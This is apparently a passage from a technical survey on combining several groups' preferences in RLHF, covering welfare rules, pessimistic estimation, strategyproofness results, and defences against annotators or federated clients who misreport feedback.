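Multi-party RLHF, which Zhong and colleagues first circulated in March 2024, uses comparisons labelled by party, where a party may be one person or a group with several annotators. Zhong and colleagues show why the labels matter with an example of two equally large parties and three options. The first party's utilities for A, B and C are 1, ½ and 0, and the second's are 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits evenly in the pooled data, so a single reward can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward for each party, the product and maximin rules both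 choose B. The sum rule ranks all three equally, since each option's utilities total 1. A coin flip between A and C would also give each party ½ on average, but the theory for rewards considers only policies that always choose the same option in a given situation.

The method has three steps:

1. Fit all the parties' rewards together. As in the previous section's linear model, each party has its own weights on r shared features condensed from d.
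2. For each party, keep every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with its comparisons.
3. Score each policy by the welfare it would produce under the least favourable of these weights, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step, called pessimism, protects against choosing options that look good only because nobody has tested them much. If a party's estimated utility is 0.8 ± 0.5 for one option and 0.6 ± 0.1 for another, the method uses the lower bounds, 0.3 and 0.5, and ranks the second option higher.

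With M parties and n comparisons from each, the policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* · √( (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's choices poorly. The same bound holds for the sum, the product and maximin. If the developer knows every party's utility to within ε, the average and the minimum are also accurate to within ε. The product is more delicate because proportional errors explode near zero, so the theory adds a constant C₀ to every reward to keep all utilities positive.

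Zhong and colleagues also show that no other policy in the class can make one party much better off than the Nash policy does without making another party worse off. The upper bound exceeds the proven lower bound by a factor of about √r, as with Park and colleagues' bound for personal policies.

The guarantee assumes that the number of comparisons from each party, n, is much larger than the number of features, d. With 4,096 features, each party would have to supply many thousands of comparisons. A hospital might manage that by pooling its doctors' answers, but an individual user couldn't. Ignoring constants, the bound for shared features improves on separate fits only when the number of parties, M, exceeds r² log d, which is about 530 for r = 8 and d = 4,096.

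### The version without rewards

Zhong and colleagues also consider parties whose own preferences may form cycles. They estimate each party's win rates, average the margins with equal weight for every party, and subtract an allowance for uncertainty. They then compute a maximal lottery from these adjusted margins. For a fixed number of options, the margin by which any rival can beat the learned policy shrinks as 1/√n.

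This lottery agrees with the sum of utilities when there are one or two parties who follow the Bradley–Terry model with a common β, but it may disagree when there are three. For example, if β = 1 and the parties' utilities for x minus their utilities for y are 1, 1 and −3, x wins 50.3% of comparisons although y has the higher total utility. The lottery is also guaranteed to avoid an option that every party likes less than another only if each party's own preferences are consistent. If all parties share the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a", the lottery chooses each option with probability 1/3, even though everyone prefers a to b.

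### Two simulations in which pooling keeps a gap

One simulation tests the version without rewards on two parties and three options. The first party supplies between 400 and 4,000 comparisons, the second always supplies twice as many, and the researchers repeat each setting 500 times. The first party prefers option 1 to option 2 in 71% of comparisons, and the second in 31%. Option 1 therefore wins 51% of the time if both parties count equally. It wins only 44% in the pooled data because the second party supplies more of it, so the pooled method chooses option 2. The method's shortfall settles at a margin of 0.021, and more data doesn't remove it.

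This gap arises because the pooled data weights the parties unequally. With equal weights, the pooled method would have the same target as the multi-party method, and the gap would disappear. The multi-party method's shortfall shrinks toward zero, but slowly. At 4,000 comparisons, the published formula gives an uncertainty allowance of about 0.10, five times the margin between the two best options. The method therefore puts roughly 40% of the probability on option 2, which leaves an average shortfall of 0.008. It would need about 99,000 comparisons from the first party to settle on option 1.

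A second simulation shows a loss that reweighting can't fix. It has 24 parties in three equal clusters, nine options and three situations, with 150 to 3,000 comparisons from each of the smaller parties and 100 repetitions. Each cluster has a favourite option that the others dislike, and everyone moderately likes a compromise option. Every comparison is against the same poor option. The compromise wins 84% of its comparisons and each favourite wins about 74%, so with enough data the pooled fit always picks the compromise. The Nash rule instead picks a different cluster's favourite in each situation.

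| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A different favourite in each situation | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Cluster 1's favourite every time | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

Taking turns leaves no cluster worse off than under the compromise and makes two better off. The pooled fit misses this because it doesn't show that each favourite belongs to a different cluster.

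The Nash rule's choice depends on the constant C₀, which Zhong and colleagues set to 8.5 in this simulation. With C₀ = 100, it would choose the policy in the last row, because adding a large constant makes the product behave like the sum. They acknowledge that different constants can produce different policies and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen constant.

### When the worst-off group is tiny, noisy or mistaken

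Maximin ignores how many people are in each group. The next table compares three rules for the commuters and quiet drivers when the assistant can randomize between the routes. The weighted product raises each group's utility to the power of that group's share, then multiplies the results.

| Commuters' share | Rule | Motorway chosen | Commuter's utility | Quiet driver's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
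| 60% | Sum | 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 60% | Weighted product | 28% | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 60% | Maximin | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | Sum or weighted product | 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1% | Maximin | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With commuters at 60%, maximin lowers the average only slightly. With commuters at 1%, it takes 0.4 from each of 99 quiet drivers to give one commuter 0.2. Defenders can reply that the rule is meant to protect people regardless of their numbers. This reply is persuasive when the small group faces serious harm, but much weaker when the group only wants to arrive sooner.

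Small groups also supply little data, and maximin is sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose 20 groups all have a true utility of 0.6 and the estimates have a typical error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.41 on average, so maximin favours a group that only looks badly off. Pessimism can make this worse. If two groups have an estimated utility of 0.6, with margins of 0.05 and 0.3, their pessimistic values are 0.55 and 0.3, and maximin favours the group the developer knows less about.

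Sorting errors can be even more damaging. Suppose the algorithm puts a few people who clicked at random into their own group. Their fitted reward is nearly the same for every answer. If its arbitrary level is below the other groups' rewards, this group is always the worst off, and the policy cannot help it. Only the penalty then matters, so training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

Leximin would avoid this, because it ignores a group that gets the same reward from every policy and moves on to the next worst-off. Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best policy would also help, because a group with a flat reward then has no shortfall and the arbitrary reward levels cancel. However, the groups' reward units must still be comparable, and small groups keep their full influence. Minimizing the largest shortfall would send the assistant along the motorway a third of the time even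 if commuters were 1% of drivers.

Another safeguard is to decide before training which groups count. Chakraborty and colleagues relate their objective to robust optimization. Protecting against every conceivable group can make a policy far too cautious, and using known groups limits this problem. Zhong and colleagues also take the parties and their weights as given. That works for hospitals or professional bodies with a recognized claim to be heard, but not for types an algorithm has inferred from a few answers per user. For those, a power mean with a moderate α is safer than strict maximin, because one wrongly inferred group can't dominate the objective unless its estimated utility is close to zero. Any rule that favours people who seem badly off still gives users a reason to exaggerate.

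## When users misreport to steer the result

Averaging reports also gives users a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three people share an assistant and must choose how detailed its answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the system uses the mean of their reports, 0.43. If the third user reports 1.0, the mean rises to 0.57, which is closer to what that user wants. The first user can respond by reporting 0, which brings the mean to 0.5. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, but two of the three reports are false, so the system can no longer calculate the mean of what people want.

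If the system uses the median, the third user's lie doesn't change the result, because the middle report is 0.5 either way. A rule is called strategyproof if no user can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Where the median's protection ends

The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each user has one ideal setting and likes settings less the further they are from it on either side. A user whose ideal lies above the median can change the result only by reporting a value below it, which moves the result further from that ideal. The condition fails for a user who wants either a one-line answer or a full explanation and dislikes everything in between.

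With several settings, the system can take the median of each separately. This remains strategyproof if a user's satisfaction is a sum of separate parts, one per setting, and every combination of settings is available. Suppose instead that the third user wants long, detailed answers but thinks a short answer should be simple. The other two both want length at 0, but one wants detail at 0 and the other wants it at 1. Honest reports produce short answers with full detail, which the third user hates. That user can get short, simple answers by reporting 0 for detail.

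The protection can also fail because the options are limited. Suppose three users score two answers, a and b, and the system serves the one with the higher median score. Answer a gets 0.1 and 0.9 from the first two users and 0.5 from the third. Answer b gets 0.6 and 0.7 from the first two and 0.4 from the third. Answer b wins, with a median of 0.6 to 0.5. But the third user prefers a, and can make it win by reporting 0.9 instead of 0.5, which raises its median to 0.9.

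Users may also try to influence which attributes the system considers. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that strategic behaviour can affect this choice as well as the weights on the attributes.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, a theorem about rules that use users' rankings to choose one option without randomness. If users may have any ranking and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial, meaning it always chooses the same user's favourite from the options that can win. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator.

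Gibbard's randomized version, from 1977, covers rules that turn users' rankings into a lottery over options. If honest reporting maximizes each user's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single user's ranking or always chooses from a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a user with probabilities fixed in advance and chooses that user's favourite.

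A policy that always gives the highest-scoring of three or more answers therefore has a dictator or can be manipulated in some population, unless users' preferences are restricted. The theorem doesn't establish how often misreporting helps a user. Someone who contributes one of 100,000 comparisons will rarely change the result and has to guess what the others will report, so a coordinated group is a more realistic concern.

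### Lies that work against existing methods

An and Du point out that the Borda ranking behind a pooled fit can give annotators a reason to misreport. In the 60/40 example, B beat A because everyone preferred B to C. If more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, A gets the highest Borda score. These supporters can still rank A first, and they misreport only their opinion of C, which they expect to lose.

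Separate rewards for each user don't remove the problem. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study users with linear utilities who can answer comparisons as if they had different weights. Their examples use two options with features a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = (0.75, 0). The first user cares only about the first feature but pretends to dislike the second as much as they like the first.

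| Rule | Second user's weights | Honest result and utilities | Result after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | (0, 1) | a: 0.5 and 0.5 | b: 0.75 and 0 |
| Maximin | (0.5, 0.5) | a: 0.5 and 0.5 | b: 0.75 and 0.375 |

The first row applies to the sum rule in Zhong and colleagues' method, and the second to MaxMin-RLHF.

A single liar can do far more damage. Suppose ten users each get 0.1 from option a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Option b also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh user claims to value that feature as strongly as the method allows, b's reported total can slightly exceed a's. The method then chooses b, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar case to show that the loss can be almost as large as the scale permits. The example depends on the honest users having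 weak preferences, so that one user reporting the maximum outweighs all of them. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would block this lie, but it would also erase honest differences in how much people have at stake.

### The price of complete honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility for k users. For policies without randomness, the proof follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule either lets one user dictate the result or chooses between at most two fixed options. Suppose the dictator among ten users values option A at 1 and option B at just under 1, while the other nine value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The dictator chooses A, which gives an average utility of about 0.1, while B would give nearly 1. A rule limited to two fixed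 options can do even worse, because both may be worthless to everyone.

If utilities are never negative, choosing a random user's favourite policy achieves this limit. Each of the k users has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, so their expected utility is at least 1/k of what any other policy could give them.

The proof for randomized policies is less secure. It assigns one particular set of utilities to each ranking, so it rules out gains from lying under the voting rule it constructs only for users with those utilities. Gibbard's theorem requires ruling out such gains for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, so this step needs a further argument.

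### Taking the median of estimated preferences

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that policies can raise or lower each feature independently, so the achievable combinations of average features form a box. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), estimates each user's weights from that user's comparisons alone, then takes the median weight for each feature. It applies the same pessimism as Zhong and colleagues' method in the previous section, choosing the policy with the highest value under the least favourable medians the data allow.

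If the weights are known exactly, the policy raises a feature as far as possible when its median weight is positive and lowers it when the median is negative. With an odd number of users, this is a majority vote on each feature. Claiming a stronger preference doesn't change a user's vote, and voting against their own preference can't help them and may hurt them.

Estimation error weakens the guarantee. Suppose one user's weight decides the median, and the estimate is 0.05 ± 0.1. The weight might be negative, so the cautious policy leaves the feature at its neutral level. By answering as if the weight were 0.5, the user gets the feature raised. The gain from any lie is at most a constant times

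κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for d features and n comparisons per user. The factor κ measures how well the user's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. Methods that assume honesty usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy. The developer chooses the pairs, so users can't change κ with their answers.

Exaggerating a preference in its true direction is harmless here, and may even protect a feature that most users want. The same bound on lost average utility therefore holds whether users are honest or follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. Up to constants, the loss is at most

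√(d·log(k/δ)/k) + k·C·√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C measures coverage of the best policy. The first term falls as users join, but the second rises. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with C = 1, the two are equal when n = k³, which means 1,000 comparisons each for ten users and a million each for a hundred. The factor k may come from the proof rather than the method, since changing every number in a list by at most ε changes its median by at most ε.

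The first term, which is meant to cover the difference between the median and the mean, has a more serious problem. According to the proof in the first version, circulated in March 2025, this difference shrinks as more users are drawn from any population with bounded weights. The commuters and quiet drivers are a counterexample. Their utility gaps in favour of the motorway are 0.5 for 60% of drivers and −1 for the other 40%, so the median is 0.5 and the mean is −0.1, however many drivers take part. The median rule keeps choosing the motorway, although the back roads have the higher average utility. The rule converges to the best average only under a further condition, such as symmetric disagreement. The first version contains no experiments.

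### Charging users for their influence

Park and colleagues use costs instead of a median. In the part of their work where users assign probabilities to answers, a user's utility falls as the combined probabilities move further from their own and as the system charges them a higher cost. Park and colleagues set the costs so that each user does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and show that their combination rule maximizes total welfare.

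The classic way to set such a cost is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. If each number in the opening example is the probability a user wants for the first of two answers, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that probability and the result, then the mean minimizes the total loss.

| Third user's report | Result | Third user's own loss | Charge | Total cost to third user |
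|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 1.0 | 0.567 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.095 |

Without the third user, the mean would be 0.35 and the other two would lose 0.045 in total. When the third user reports honestly, the other two lose 0.059, so the third user is charged the difference, 0.014. The lie brings the result closer to the third user's ideal, but it raises the charge by more than the user gains.

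Payments can make even the mean strategyproof, but they depend on assumptions that rarely hold for ordinary feedback. The system must know how users trade money against an unwanted answer, and the result maximizes welfare fairly only if everyone values money equally. Few people would press a feedback button that might cost them money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. Payments are more plausible for hospitals or companies that negotiate over a shared system, or for contracted annotators whose pay the developer already controls. But an annotator who won't use the system may care more about saving effort than about the policy.

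### Random dictatorship and the impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues approach the problem by asking what each model does to its users. They assume linear utilities and a known distribution of two-way choices that the system will face. A model's impact is the vector

ψ = average of (P(first option) − ½) · (φ(first) − φ(second)).

A user with weights w gains w · ψ compared with a coin flip, the measure described in the section on lost utility. Total welfare is therefore linear in ψ, though it is a complicated function of the model's parameters. The possible impacts form a convex set called the impact space, and average utility is highest at the point in this set that lies furthest in the direction of the users' average weights.

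Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule in effect offers each user a menu that depends only on the other users' reports, and gives that user their favourite item on it. In the opening example, the median offers the third user every setting from 0.2 to 0.5, and an honest report gets the best of these, 0.5. The mean offers everything from 0.23 to 0.57, but an honest report gets 0.43, so the user can get a better result by lying.

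They then construct strategyproof rules by letting users vote on each choice separately. A vote records only which option the user prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. The rule may follow the majority or make the model's probabilities match the vote shares, as long as extra votes never hurt an option. This avoids Gibbard's conclusion because each vote has only two options and a user's total gain is a sum over choices. The construction doesn't extend directly to an assistant that must pick one of many possible answers.

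Matching vote shares is equivalent to random dictatorship. A developer could train a separate model for each user and draw one at random, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can give every user the same expected gain as that draw, either exactly or as closely as desired. Matching vote shares can lower average utility. In the driver example, 60% of users are commuters, so the assistant proposes the motorway 60% of the time and average utility is 0.58. Always proposing the back roads would give 0.64, and a coin flip would give 0.59.

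Random dictatorship thus achieves 91% of the best average utility but does slightly worse than a coin flip. This difference in the zero point is also why the 1/k guarantee does not hold in the impact space. When gains can be negative, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total, typically because a few people have a very strong preference and nearly everyone else has a weak opposite one.

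Pooled RLHF is itself strategyproof in one special case, when training and use involve the same two-way choices in the same proportions. The fitted model then gives users the same expected gains as asking a random labeller each time. When labellers always choose the option they prefer, this is a vote on each choice. Pretending to prefer C to B then hurts labellers who prefer B, because the system will choose C over B more often in use. The earlier lie worked because the policy picked only the highest-scoring option, so the false votes for C did them no such harm. A small λ therefore restores the incentive to lie, as does using the comparisons to rank options that users will never see side by side.

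Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these effects from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (2,387 annotators). Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the highest possible total in all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. When choices were close to deterministic, its gains also varied least between people. Some annotators of language-model answers still did worse under both random dictatorship and the policy that maximized the total than under a coin flip. The calculations treated everyone's fitted preferences as honest, so they measure how much is lost by using a strategyproof rule but not how much people lie.

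### Careless and malicious users

Strategyproof rules address users who misreport to get a better result for themselves, not users who answer carelessly. If 10% of drivers clicked at random, the motorway's win rate would fall from 54% to 53.6%, which weakens the signal without reversing it. Developers can respond with quality checks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses differences in performance between models to filter and weight comparisons from unvetted users. However, someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's answers could look careless.

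*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to schemes that pay people for opinions nobody can check. The simplest, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. This encourages attention when people expect others to see what they see, but a user with an unusual taste earns more by giving the answer they expect from the majority. Another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

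Malicious users may want to damage the system even at a cost to themselves, so they may lie even when they can't gain by it. The important question is therefore how much they can change the result. If each user submits a single report and fewer than half of the users are malicious, the median always stays within the range of the honest reports. Under random dictatorship, 1% of users control 1% of the output, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for instructions that could hurt someone. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe learning methods from other researchers that tolerate a limited fraction of corrupted comparisons, whatever the attacker's motive.

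### When the server sees only model updates

In federated training, a client can misreport its number of comparisons and its model update, as well as its users' answers. If the server weights clients by the number of comparisons they claim to hold, a client with 1,000 can claim 9,000. It can also multiply its update by ten or calculate it from made-up comparisons. If the server uses plain averaging and doesn't limit the size of updates, a client that can predict the others' uploads can set the shared model's parameters to any values it chooses.

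Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that honesty is exactly optimal when users report their weights directly, so the guarantee for the median of estimates holds in the narrow case where clients send fitted weights instead of comparisons, the features form a box, and every client counts equally. Taking the median of ordinary neural-network updates doesn't provide the same guarantee, because a user's utility isn't a sum of separate effects from each parameter. Training also takes many rounds, so a lie in one round can change what other clients send in the next.

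Votes are easier to protect because the server can publish a fixed list of two-way choices and let each client send one vote on each. The rules based on separate votes remain strategyproof even if phones randomly flip some votes for privacy with a fixed probability below one half, because an honest vote still raises the chance of the preferred option. The server can calculate vote shares from totals without seeing individual votes, but the system must still ensure that each client votes only once. Payments are harder to combine with federated training because calculating a user's charge requires working out how much the other clients would have gained without that user.

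Limits on each client's influence hold up best against misreporting because they don't depend on anyone's motives. If the server averages updates from N clients equally and shrinks any update longer than c to length c, changing one client's upload moves the average by at most 2c/N in that round. Honest clients with unusual preferences may also need large updates, so a low limit weakens their influence too.
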